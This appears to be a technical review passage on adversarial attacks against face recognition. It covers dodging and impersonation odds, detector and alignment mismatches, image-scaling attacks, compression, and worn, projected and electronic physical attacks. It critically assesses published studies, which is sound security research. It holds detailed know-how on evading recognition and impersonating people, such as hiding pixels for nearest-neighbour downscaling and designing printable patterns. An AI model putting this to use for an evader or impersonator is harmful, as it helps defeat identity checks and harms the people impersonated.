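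NIST scores video searches by this any-frame rule. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the example of a woman called Marcia. The software loses her and finds her again, so it runs three searches on one clip, which score 1.626, 2.798 and 4.498 on that algorithm's own scale. At a threshold of 4.0 only the last search identifies her, but NIST still counts the clip as a success. Frames in which the software finds no face don't matter if it identifies her later. The rule makes success easier, but many of the videos are hard. On footage of people crossing a concourse, the lowest miss rate was 35% in 2015 and 5% in 2024. NIST did not test people who were deliberately trying to evade recognition. Some production cars use a related rule, keeping a traffic sign in memory once they have read it.

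In impersonation, repeated attempts help the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, again independently. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If the system locks after five failures, as Apple's phones do, the probability is lower but still 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

An operator can also require several matching frames before the system acts, which, like raising the threshold, makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. If an alert requires at least three matches in ten frames, the man who dodges each frame with probability 0.9 escapes with probability 0.93 instead of 0.35. An impersonator with a 0.1 chance per frame succeeds under the same rule with probability 0.07 instead of 0.65.

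Consecutive frames are unlikely to be independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second captures ten in less than half a second, during which the face, the artefact and the light hardly change. The model doesn't change, so if a pattern made on a surrogate fails to transfer to it in one frame, later frames will mostly fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, all frames have the same outcome, so ten frames give the attack no more chance of success than one.

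As an intermediate case, suppose conditions favour the attacker on half of all occasions. The dodger then escapes each frame with probability 0.99 on good occasions and 0.81 on bad ones, which still averages 0.9. Over ten frames he escapes with probability ½(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) ≈ 0.51. The middle row below also assumes that the impersonator succeeds with probability 0.19 per attempt on good occasions and 0.01 on bad ones, which averages 0.1.

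| Illustrative case | Dodging all 10 frames | Impersonation within 10 attempts | Impersonation within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Good and bad occasions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Same outcome every time | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Correlation of this kind always helps the dodger and hurts the impersonator, because the average of q¹⁰ over different occasions is at least as large as the tenth power of the average q. A police force can try to weaken it by using two cameras at different angles, which give more nearly independent looks than extra frames of one video. A phone thief can try to weaken it by changing something between attempts instead of presenting the same mask five times.

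### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a worn pattern survives the camera and preprocessing in 60% of attempts. In half of the attempts that get this far, it moves the score across the threshold, and a fifth of those also pass spoof detection. The probability of passing all three is

P(C) · P(M | C) · P(S | C, M) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06,

where C stands for capture, M for the match, S for passing the spoof check, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each rate after the first applies only to attempts that have passed the earlier stages.

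It is tempting to take a capture rate from one paper, a match rate from another and a spoof-detection rate from a third, and multiply them. But those are usually rates over different sets of attempts. Suppose half of all patterns are bold and half are faint. Bold ones match 90% of the time but pass the spoof check only 5% of the time, while faint ones match 10% of the time and pass 35% of the time. Separate studies using both kinds would report averages of 50% and 20%, and with a capture rate of 60% the product is again 0.06. The actual figure is

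0.6 × ½(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35) = 0.024,

because the patterns that match are mostly the ones that spoof detection catches. The error can also go the other way. If good lighting helps with both the match and the spoof check, the same averages can produce 0.096. If all we know is that attacks pass the three stages in 60%, 50% and 20% of attempts, the share that passes all of them could be anything from zero to 20%.

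Stages can also affect each other directly. Croft and colleagues found that a pattern computed to mislead the embedding model also shifted the face detector's box, even though the detector and model were the ones used to design the attack. When the detector drew a new box on the altered image, the similarity between an original photograph and its LowKey copy rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which undid part of the attack. Tests that reuse the original box don't measure this effect. Researchers can also count losses twice. If they photograph people wearing patterned glasses and report how many photographs match, the result already includes losses at the camera, and multiplying it by a separate capture rate includes them again.

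A failure to find the face helps a dodger but keeps an intruder out, so it enters the two calculations differently. Suppose a pattern prevents detection in 30% of attempts. When the system does find the face, the pattern lowers the wearer's score below the threshold half of the time. Against a single image from a street camera, dodging then succeeds with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

An intruder at a locked door might use an impersonation pattern that has the same effect on detection, so the system finds the face 70% of the time. If the pattern produces the desired match in 20% of those cases, the intruder gets in with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

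NIST's usual scoring counts a failure to process an image as a missed match. Grother and colleagues consider this correct for access control, where enrolled users want the system to recognise them, but not for tasks such as detecting visa fraud, where an applicant may submit a bad image on purpose. For such tasks, they recommend investigating the failure as though it were a false alarm. In the example above, this would reduce undetected dodging from 0.65 to 0.35. A visa office can investigate because it knows somebody has submitted a photograph, but when a street camera finds no face, its operator usually has nothing to investigate.

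## Digital experiments: face detection, cropping, resizing and compression

An experiment on image files can change one processing step while keeping the photographs, the attack and the recognition model the same. Any change in the success rate then comes from that step. Such experiments have found that image preparation can make an attack fail even when the attacker has the target's recognition model, though the drop in success rate varies greatly between attacks.

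### A different face detector

Croft and colleagues used 3,000 photographs, ten each of 300 people, from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity portraits. They tested three dodging attacks: LowKey; MIM, the momentum attack described earlier; and TIP-IM, which pushes a face's embedding away from the original and towards those of other people. They computed and tested every attack on the same ArcFace model, so only the preparation of the photographs differed. They tried seven open-source face detectors and four resizing methods, varying one at a time, which gave 11 set-ups and, for the three attacks, 33 sets of altered photographs.

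When the attacker and the system used the same detector, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The table gives LowKey's success rates for four of the detectors.

| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses RetinaFace | System uses Centerface | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 94% | 66% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Centerface | 58% | 53% | 100% | 22% |
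| OpenCV | 94% | 92% | 92% | 100% |

Croft and colleagues report a loss of "up to 78%", which is the worst-case drop in percentage points, from 100% to 22%. The seven detectors form 42 mismatched pairs. LowKey still succeeded at least 90% of the time in 23 of these pairs and less than 60% of the time in 12. In all 12, the attacker had used Dlib, MediaPipe or Centerface.

The direction of the mismatch also matters. An attack computed with Centerface's box mostly failed on the OpenCV system, while an attack computed with OpenCV's box succeeded 92% of the time on the Centerface system. The systems' different thresholds probably explain part of this asymmetry. TIP-IM was more robust than the other two attacks, with a worst-case success rate of 51%. It applies random rotations and shifts while computing the pattern, but it was also allowed larger pixel changes (up to 12 instead of 8), so the experiment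 does not show which of these helped.

### Why a different box weakens the pattern

A face crop is a small map of part of the photograph. If the detector's box starts at horizontal position a and is w pixels wide, a point at position X in the photograph lands at

u = 112 (X − a) / w

in a crop 112 pixels wide. Suppose one detector's box starts at 300 and is 400 pixels wide, while another's starts at 280 and is 500 wide. A spot at X = 500 lands at 56 in the first crop and at about 49 in the second. A stripe 40 pixels wide becomes 11.2 pixels wide in the first and 9.0 in the second. The face moves and shrinks in the same way, but training on varied photographs makes a recognition model fairly tolerant of that. The attacker computed the pattern for only one position and size. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) had already proposed random cropping and rescaling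 as a defence for this reason.

Croft and colleagues measured how much the detectors' boxes overlap by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together. For attacks computed with Centerface, overlap accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the loss. Heat maps suggested that ArcFace relied on different parts of the face when the crop changed, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

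The pattern also shifts the detector's box, as the earlier LowKey example showed. The success rates above don't include the effect of this shift, because the system reused the box from the unaltered photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on pictures attacked using MTCNN, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94% on average, and the similarity between a MIM picture and its original rose from −0.16 to 0. They give no success rates for this white-box test, but a similarity of 0 is typical of two strangers, so most of these attacks probably still worked.

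As a remedy, they averaged the attack's objective over nine versions of the photograph at each step, five with crops from different detectors and four with random scales and resizing methods. Against the OpenCV system, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90%, MIM's from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%. The abstract claims an improvement of up to 27%, but the largest gain in the results is 24 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

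The test probably overstates how well the remedy would work against an unknown system, because the attack used detectors from the same software library as the systems it targeted. Croft and colleagues also applied the remedy only to attacks that started from MTCNN, so they did not test it on the pairs where LowKey had succeeded 22% of the time.

The resizing method, or interpolation, made little difference in most cases. For LowKey, similarity to the original stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 across every combination of the four methods. But MIM barely changed the embedding when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one pixel and discards those around it. The attacker then gets gradients only for the few pixels that are copied, and other resizing methods average out the changes to them. This does not explain why the attack also failed on a system that used nearest-neighbour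 resizing itself.

These results all come from one recognition model tested on celebrity portraits that were already aligned, with no camera involved. The success rates are based on the lenient 5% false match rate mentioned earlier, and the threshold of 0.15 in one of the paper's figures is only an illustration.

### Alignment and the pixel grid

Croft and colleagues did not study alignment, but Parlayıcı and colleagues did, and also tested attacks on models other than the surrogates. They surveyed 13 published methods for protecting photographs and found that only TIP-IM both detected and aligned faces in its own evaluation. Most of the others passed the model a resized copy of the whole photograph or of the detector's bounding box.

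The researchers scored the same 1,000 altered portraits both ways. They used the momentum attack and an attack of their own, which concentrates its changes where they are likely to matter most. The last column of the table shows the results when they included alignment in calculating the pattern.

| Attack and target models | Whole photograph resized | Face detected, aligned and cropped | Same preparation, pattern computed through alignment |
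|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, four older models | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues' attack, four older models | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Momentum, three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues' attack, three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

No attack used the three newer models as surrogates, so results on those models better indicate how the attacks would perform against an unseen system. The momentum attack looks moderately dangerous in the usual test but nearly useless when images are prepared realistically, unless the attacker accounts for that preparation.

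Alignment may also reduce the effect of changing the face detector. On the older models, replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace changed the momentum attack's success only from 24.4% to 25.2%, even though the two detectors placed facial landmarks 3.24 pixels apart. Alignment could explain this because it moves both sets of landmarks to the same template. But the two detectors also draw similar boxes, and LowKey transferred between them almost perfectly without alignment in the earlier experiment. The comparison therefore does not show whether alignment would make an attack computed with Centerface work against OpenCV.

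To find the source of the loss, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of realistic preparation one at a time. The momentum attack lost 4.7 percentage points to cropping, 26.6 to resizing to the aligned scale and 1.5 to rotation. It regained 1.8 points because the pattern also disturbed the landmarks, which made the face harder to recognise. Resizing also caused the largest loss for the researchers' own attack, which weakened because the face reached the model 1.28 times larger than in the whole-photograph test. The momentum attack, by contrast, failed even when the scale stayed the same, because the aligned crop samples the photograph at different positions. The losses from resizing depend on the positions and scale at which the software samples the photograph, which is compatible with the finding that the interpolation formula used to blend pixels matters little.

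In a separate test, the researchers changed only the sampling positions. Shrinking a picture from 256 to 112 pixels a side samples it at 112 positions in each direction. Moving those positions by half an output pixel cut the momentum attack's success rate against one model from 66.0% to 10.5%, while the researchers' own attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any model. The momentum attack lost more mainly because its pattern is finer. When the researchers restricted it to coarser patterns, its average loss from the shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2.

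Some apparent transfer between models may come from a shared pixel grid. FaceNet normally takes larger images than the surrogates used against it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made it use the surrogates' grid, the momentum attack's loss under realistic preparation grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. An older experiment, *CAAD 2018* (2018), found that enlarging, shrinking and restoring an image only slightly weakened gradient-based transfer attacks. Those images ended at their original size, which may be why the adversarial patterns survived.

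Realistic image preparation can also help an attack designed for it. TIP-IM computes its pattern on aligned crops, and its success rate rose from 17.8% in the whole-photograph test to 42.9% after alignment.

The losses apply to dodging, but Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested two impersonation methods that hide their changes in digital make-up, with thresholds set separately for each type of preparation. AMT-GAN lost 1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, and DiffAM gained 8.1. Both patterns are coarse enough to remain almost intact after the half-pixel shift, so these results do not show how a finer impersonation pattern would perform.

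### Attacks on resizing itself

An attacker can also hide one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears only when software shrinks the image. *Decamouflage* (2020), which proposes a way to detect such images, credits Xiao and colleagues with demonstrating the attack on widely used machine learning software. In its example, a picture that looks like a sheep to a person becomes a picture of a wolf when it is shrunk for the model.

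*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) treats the design of such a file as an optimisation problem. Let S be the picture people should see and T the one the model should receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that produces T after shrinking:

minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖ ≤ ε.

The attack works because some resizing methods use only a small fraction of the image's pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 112 pixels a side keeps 12,544 of about 1.05 million pixels, or 1.2%. An attacker who replaces only those pixels controls everything the model receives and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

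According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker needs to know the resizing algorithm and the output size but nothing about the model. After resizing, the model receives an ordinary photograph of the other person, so the attack does not have to transfer between models, and impersonation is no harder than dodging. In face recognition, the attacker would also have to predict the detector's box closely, because it determines which pixels the resizing step keeps. The attacker would have to supply the image file directly, since a person standing in front of a camera cannot set individual pixels.

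Developers can largely prevent the attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that only some popular platforms were vulnerable by default. Antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before discarding any, eliminated the attack in the form tested but reduced performance by a couple of percent.

### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each wave, c, to a multiple of a step size q:

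c′ = q · round(c / q).

The steps are generally larger for fine waves, and they grow as the quality setting falls. Compression erases many small changes but can enlarge a few. Suppose q is 20. If an attack changes c from 33 to 37, both values round to 40 and the change disappears. If it changes c from 29 to 31, the values round to 20 and 40, so the change becomes ten times larger.

JPEG compression was an early proposed defence. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and colleagues found it weakened attacks even at a fairly high quality setting of 75. Shin and Song then showed that attackers could overcome much of this protection by replacing JPEG's rounding step with a smooth approximation and computing gradients through it. JPEG works best against attacks that barely succeed. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that it undid many query-based attacks.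 These attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, so a slight disturbance restores the right one.

The coarseness of the pattern again makes a large difference for faces. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, compression at a quality setting of 30 cut the momentum attack's success rate from 55.9% to 28.7%, but cut that of their own attack only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Compression without an attack caused no failed matches. These tests used whole photographs, so alignment would reduce the attacks' success further.

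Results from other tasks vary as widely. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that locate buttons on a computer screen. Compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on one model from 75% to below 21%, and that of targeted attacks to below 5%. These attacks had not been designed to withstand compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light compression slightly weakened attacks on software that detects AI-generated images, but heavier compression impaired the detectors enough to outweigh this benefit.

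The effect of compression also depends on whether it comes before or after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested a classifier of small images with 79% accuracy on clean images. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 23%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 46%. When they compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8%. The paper gives conflicting figures for the attack without compression (23% in the text and 10% in a table), so it is uncertain how much compressing first strengthened the attack. A pattern worn in front of a camera always comes before compression, while an injection attack may come after it.

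Strong compression can remove an adversarial pattern, but it can also remove the details that identify a face. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face crops to 1,024 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. Of the compression methods they tested, JPEG 2000, a successor to JPEG, removed adversarial patterns most effectively. It also caused the system to reject about 38% of genuine pairs on one dataset, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Their own method, developed at the biometrics company Innovatrics, preserved identity far better but removed the least of the attack. This trade-off is awkward for a border gate. It may make strong compression useless as a defence in a watchlist search, because a wanted person benefits from a missed match whether the attack or the compression causes it.

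Newer compression software uses neural networks, which attackers can target directly. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) notes that adversarial patterns computed on one such network may transfer to others the attacker has not seen.

### Video compression

Street cameras commonly send compressed video, and formats such as H.264 and H.265 store much of it as differences between frames. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), which studies hidden marks meant to survive copying, explains that no compact differentiable formula reproduces these formats' effect on an image. An attacker therefore cannot compute gradients through them as easily as through an approximation of JPEG. The paper adds that watermarking researchers seldom test against real video compression.

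Tests of attacks on video models have been similarly mild. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025), which manipulates video search results, applied JPEG to the frames and shuffled their order. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025), which tries to stop AI models from describing a video, converted its altered videos to the lossless format FFV1. It also halved their width and height, and the attack remained effective when the alterations were computed with that resizing included. Neither test reproduces the losses of H.264, so neither shows whether an adversarial face would survive a street camera's video stream.

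## Laboratory experiments with worn, printed and projected attacks

When someone wears a pattern or projects it onto a face, the camera records a printed, painted or illuminated copy of the attacker's computed pattern. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks, the printer's resolution and the material (such as paper or silk) limit how much of the pattern reaches the face, and the camera's resolution, distance and angle limit how much reaches the model. Researchers measure these losses in rooms where they control the light, pose and distance.

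### Printed glasses, hats and masks

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes spectacle frames printed with adversarial colour patterns. Attackers with full access to a model could wear them to dodge recognition or impersonate someone. The frames cover about 8% of the face image and are an ordinary thing to wear.

A search that considers only the model tends to produce patterns that a printer cannot reproduce. The researchers therefore added two penalties to the attack's objective, one for abrupt changes and one for unprintable colours. Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), later used the same frame shape and this objective:

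maximise E[L(δ)] − ω₁ TV(δ) − ω₂ NPS(δ),

where L measures the attack's progress, E averages it over poses, distances and small shifts of the glasses, and ω₁ and ω₂ set the weight of each penalty. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ [(δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²].

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 between two neighbouring pixels adds 0.36 to the penalty, while six steps of 0.1 cover the same range and add only 0.06. The penalty therefore steers the search toward gradual changes, which are easier to print and photograph and look less strange.

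To set the non-printability score (NPS), Cohen and Sharif printed a palette of greys from 0 to 255, photographed it with their infrared camera, and found that the printer could reproduce only values from 40 to 180. A pixel with a value of 200 is 20 above that range and adds 20 to the penalty, while a pixel with a value of 100 adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues cite a later experiment with hats, AdvHat, in which the 2016 frames did not fool newer recognition models. A 2018 follow-up to the 2016 work, *Adversarial Generative Nets*, generated frames that looked more like real glasses. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), the researchers trained the generator on real eyeglass designs because "inconspicuous" is hard to write as a formula.

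AdvHat used a printed sticker on a hat and modelled how the sticker would appear on the face. Other groups printed patterns on face masks, and one penalised black areas to make the mask look less unusual. Researchers have also tried stickers, 3D-printed face meshes and, in *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), patches shown on a phone screen.

Size affects how well all of these attacks work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, cite a sticker attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% when the stickers grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the image. A larger sticker gives the attacker more pixels to control, but it also hides more of the face.

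### Glasses and lasers for infrared cameras

Near-infrared cameras supply their own invisible light, so they work in the dark and are less affected by changes in room lighting. Cohen and Sharif name Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as products that use them. They tested whether adversarial glasses could still work when the camera records no colour.

Three people wore the printed frames in a dark room, facing an infrared camera surrounded by infrared lamps. The system compared each infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photographs of about 360 people and chose the most similar. The researchers attacked six open models, including versions with smaller galleries and one trained to resist patches. They made a separate pair of glasses and took ten photographs for each combination of wearer, model and goal.

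Glasses designed on the model under attack succeeded at dodging in 98% of photographs and at impersonation in 78%. Against the hardened model, impersonation fell to 37% but dodging only to 97%. Infrared imaging is therefore not a defence in itself, because an attacker can calibrate the printer for it. However, the system had no similarity threshold, so an impersonator only had to look more like the chosen person than like anyone else in the gallery, which is easier than also passing a strict threshold. The test also did not include Face ID's depth map.

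Transfer was much weaker. Among three related models, glasses designed on one model and worn in front of another dodged recognition in 44% of photographs on average, compared with 88% for attacks on image files. The impersonation rate fell from 44% for image files to 25% for worn glasses. Against ResNeSt, which has a different architecture, the dodging rate fell from 40% to 4%, and no worn impersonation attack transferred. Cohen and Sharif did not use the methods described earlier for improving transfer, which they expect would raise these rates.

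An attacker can also shine infrared light at the camera or onto the face. *Invisible Mask* (2018) reported a success rate of over 70% in a study of a photograph dataset. According to *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, the live experiment in *Invisible Mask* had one attacker, who matched four targets, and the researchers did not check the dataset study against physical attacks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera, which produced a blurred spot and rings over the face in the image. In a preliminary test, five people tried 190 power settings against FaceNet. On average, only 18 settings (9%) produced a dodge, meaning that the system found a face but did not recognise the wearer. A weak beam leaves the face recognisable, and a strong one stops the system from finding any face. The researchers then simulated the beam to choose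 settings in advance, and they give 80% success within eight seconds as an example result. They assume that the attacker stands 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera and keeps the laser pointed at it.

They also ran two current detectors on published pictures of people wearing older infrared-lamp glasses, which were designed to prevent face detection, and both detectors found the faces.

### A patch on the forehead

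*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes GaP, a greyscale rectangle for the forehead designed without using gradients. The program tries 32 random soft-edged blobs on the patch, one at a time, measures the ArcFace similarity score each produces, and keeps the blob that lowers the score most. It then repeats this from the improved patch. The abstract gives a total of about 10,000 queries, but the description of the method mentions a budget of about 20,000. The search uses two photographs of one person, but the finished patch is meant to work on anybody.

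Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera and turning their heads by up to 15 degrees, in one-minute videos recorded indoors and in daylight. The paper's limitations section mentions only indoor conditions, which contradicts its results. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99%.

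FaceNet is easier to disturb than ArcFace, which may partly explain the apparently unusually strong transfer to it. In tests on image files, a plain rectangle of the same size made ArcFace fail on 2% of pairs from a standard face dataset and FaceNet on 16%. A piece of another person's forehead, pasted in the same place, made ArcFace fail on 6% and FaceNet on 68%. GaP made ArcFace fail on 81% and FaceNet on 86%. Most of GaP's success on FaceNet may therefore come from covering the forehead with something face-like, whereas its success on ArcFace clearly came mostly from the optimisation. Nobody wore the plain rectangle or the pasted forehead, and the paper gives no error rate for the same people without a patch.

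ArcFace still identified the wearers in roughly a third of frames, which would probably be enough for a street camera to raise an alert. Kaznacheev and colleagues apparently counted a frame as misidentified when a stranger's photograph scored higher than the wearer's own, so some wearers might have remained on a candidate list. They did not test any commercial systems, and they expect human observers to notice the patch.

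### Painted stripes and chevrons

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent trials in *Adversarial Camouflage*. They used only stripes and chevrons that a person could paint on a face in five to ten minutes, and chose the widths, angles and colours using gradients. They photographed 20 people with no paint, with a random pattern and with two optimised patterns. They tested ten open models on the 1,120 photographs, which covered five poses and two distances.

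| Pattern | Average failures, simulated paint | Average failures, real paint |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1% | 0.5% |
| Random | 12% | 5% |
| Optimised stripes | 31% | 17% |
| Optimised chevrons | 74% | 20% |

For the simulated results, the researchers used ChatGPT's image generator to paint the patterns onto 92 existing photographs. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated the effect of the best one. Real paint lowered similarity scores noticeably, but often not below the threshold. Each volunteer's photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, so the scores started high.

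Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The chevrons were designed on TransFace, which uses a transformer (a newer type of network), but TransFace failed on only 9% of the comparisons with real paint. Two versions of FaceNet, which were not used in the design, failed on 45% and 51%. A large network of the kind often used with ArcFace failed on 5%. As with the forehead patch, success against FaceNet is weak evidence of success against stronger models.

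Several volunteers reported that, while painted, they could not unlock their phones with Face ID. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold may explain this. They do not say how many volunteers reported the problem or whether the random pattern had the same effect.

### Projected light

Projector attacks are used for impersonation more often than forehead patches and face paint, because light can add features to a face without hiding those underneath. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a portable projector and a phone camera in an office with fixed lighting. They projected the attacks onto the faces of five people and onto five artificial faces: two head moulds, two resin masks and a silicone mask.

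They designed the pattern to allow for the limitations of the equipment. The projector's true resolution is lower than its input resolution, so they made the pixels within each small block as similar as possible. They used grey because the projector distorted colours, and they simulated moiré, the bands that appear when a camera photographs a projected image. They also computed each pattern on five views of the attacker's face so that they didn't have to align the projector exactly.

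Similarity to the target was about 14% lower on average for the projected attacks than for their digital versions. The researchers report a success rate of nearly 100%, but they took three photographs of each attacker and kept the best score. They also chose their thresholds, such as 0.28 for ArcFace, to maximize accuracy on a public dataset rather than to keep false matches extremely rare. Real attackers scored an average of 0.67 on ArcFace with patterns designed on that model, and 0.46 and 0.47 with patterns designed on the other two. A threshold of 0.50 would therefore stop the average transferred attack but not the average white-box attack.

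Jiang and colleagues also report average confidence scores from three commercial services. Without the services' thresholds, readers can't tell from these scores whether any service would have accepted the attacker.

### Interference with the camera's electronics

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, disturbed the camera instead of altering the face. A loop of copper wire, held on or within a few centimetres of an unmodified phone, emitted a radio signal that produced coloured vertical lines in the picture. This is neither a presentation attack, because the attacker shows nothing to the camera, nor the usual injection attack, because the image still comes from the sensor. The researchers did not compute the signal from any recognition model, so the disturbance is closer to sabotage than to an adversarial example.

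The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen rather than live faces, with and without the signal, and seven recognition programs processed the videos. The rate of failed matches rose to the 100% reported in the abstract only with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model not trained specifically for faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, two models from InsightFace, a widely used open-source project, had no failed matches. The rate of failed matches rose from between 5% and 6% to about 8% for three older or smaller models, and from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial product.

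VeriLook failed for 11 of the 50 people, and for those 11 it failed in every frame. This is the extreme case from the earlier calculations, in which more frames from the same camera do not increase the chance of a match.

The rates are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers set their thresholds using 1,225 comparisons between different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% depends on about one comparison. They also describe scoring each person by comparing frames from the same video. A deployed system would compare a disturbed frame with a clean stored photograph, which could well be harder to match. The paper's separate "physical attack success" figure, 56% for one model, counts any person whose failure rate rose, even slightly.

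Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that ArcFace's training method protects against the interference, because both InsightFace models use that method. GhostFaceNet also uses it but was affected, which they attribute to the model's small size. The experiment did not test the effect of size separately.

### How much the camera takes away

The table compares digital and physical results where a study reports both. The averages for glasses and projected light combine results for individual models.

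| Attack | Measure | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared glasses, dodging, white-box | Success rate | 100% | 98% |
| Infrared glasses, impersonation, white-box | Success rate | 86% | 78% |
| Infrared glasses, dodging, transfer between related models | Success rate | 88% | 44% |
| Infrared glasses, impersonation, transfer between related models | Success rate | 44% | 25% |
| Forehead patch, ArcFace | Failed pairs; misidentified frames | 69–81% | 63–72% |
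| Forehead patch, FaceNet | Failed pairs; misidentified frames | 86–87% | 92–99% |
| Painted chevrons, ten models | Recognition failures | 74% | 20% |
| Projected light on real people, white-box | Similarity to target | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Projected light on real people, transfer | Similarity to target | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Some of the variation comes from differences in what was measured. For the forehead patch, the digital figure is the share of pairs below a threshold, while the physical figure depends on how many strangers are in the database. The attack on FaceNet appears to work better in front of a camera, but this does not mean that wearing the patch made it stronger. For the glasses, the digital attacks left out the smoothness, printability and pose terms, so the two columns give results for different patterns.

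The size of the similarity margin may also explain why dodging barely declined in the white-box test but halved in the transfer test. In digital white-box dodging with the glasses, the wearer's image typically scored 0.35 to 0.50 higher in similarity to a stranger than to the wearer, so printing could remove much of this margin without changing the result. A transferred attack probably starts with a smaller margin, so the same loss would defeat it more often.

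The projector results seem to conflict with this, since scores fell by 21% in white-box tests but by only 11% in transfer tests. This may be because a white-box attack gets part of its score from fine details that work only on its surrogate, and the projector blurs those details. The features that transfer may be coarser and survive projection better, as coarse patterns did in the experiments on cropping and compression. The transferred scores still ended up lower and closer to any threshold.

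Preparation for the physical conditions probably explains much of the rest. Jiang and colleagues modelled their projector, and Cohen and Sharif measured their printer. The face painters worked by hand from a design tested with an image generator, which may not have reproduced how skin flexes and reflects light.

### Telling an adversarial effect from plain occlusion

Anything on a face hides part of it, and recognition gets worse when it has less of the face to work with. If a patterned patch makes a system fail, the pattern may have misled the model, or the patch may simply have covered the eyebrows. To separate the two, researchers need the same people to wear an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place:

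adversarial effect = failure rate with the optimised pattern − failure rate with the ordinary pattern.

In the face-paint trial, this difference is about 15 percentage points (20% − 5%). For the forehead patch on FaceNet, it is 70 points when the control is the plain rectangle and 18 when it is another person's forehead, so the choice of control can change the conclusion. Both FaceNet figures come from image files. Kaznacheev and colleagues' paper describes the plain rectangle as grey in one place and as random noise in another.

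A single random pattern is a weak control, since some random patterns impair recognition much more than others. Borsukiewicz and colleagues overlaid 100 random patterns on photographs, and one version of FaceNet still recognised 84% of faces on average, but only 27% with the most damaging pattern. A researcher who happened to choose that pattern as the control would conclude that optimisation achieved very little.

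Cohen and Sharif partly addressed the problem by having their wearers put on spectacle frames for the ordinary infrared photographs too. The six models correctly identified 91% to almost 100% of all ordinary photographs. But the three wearers supplied only a small share of those photographs, and the paper does not report their results separately.

Impersonation needs a different control, because a blank patch is very unlikely to make someone match a chosen stranger. Resemblance to the target is a more plausible explanation for success than occlusion. Jiang and colleagues start their search from a greyscale picture of the target's face, and some of that likeness may remain in the projected pattern. Projecting the unaltered picture would show how much the optimisation adds, but they report no such test.

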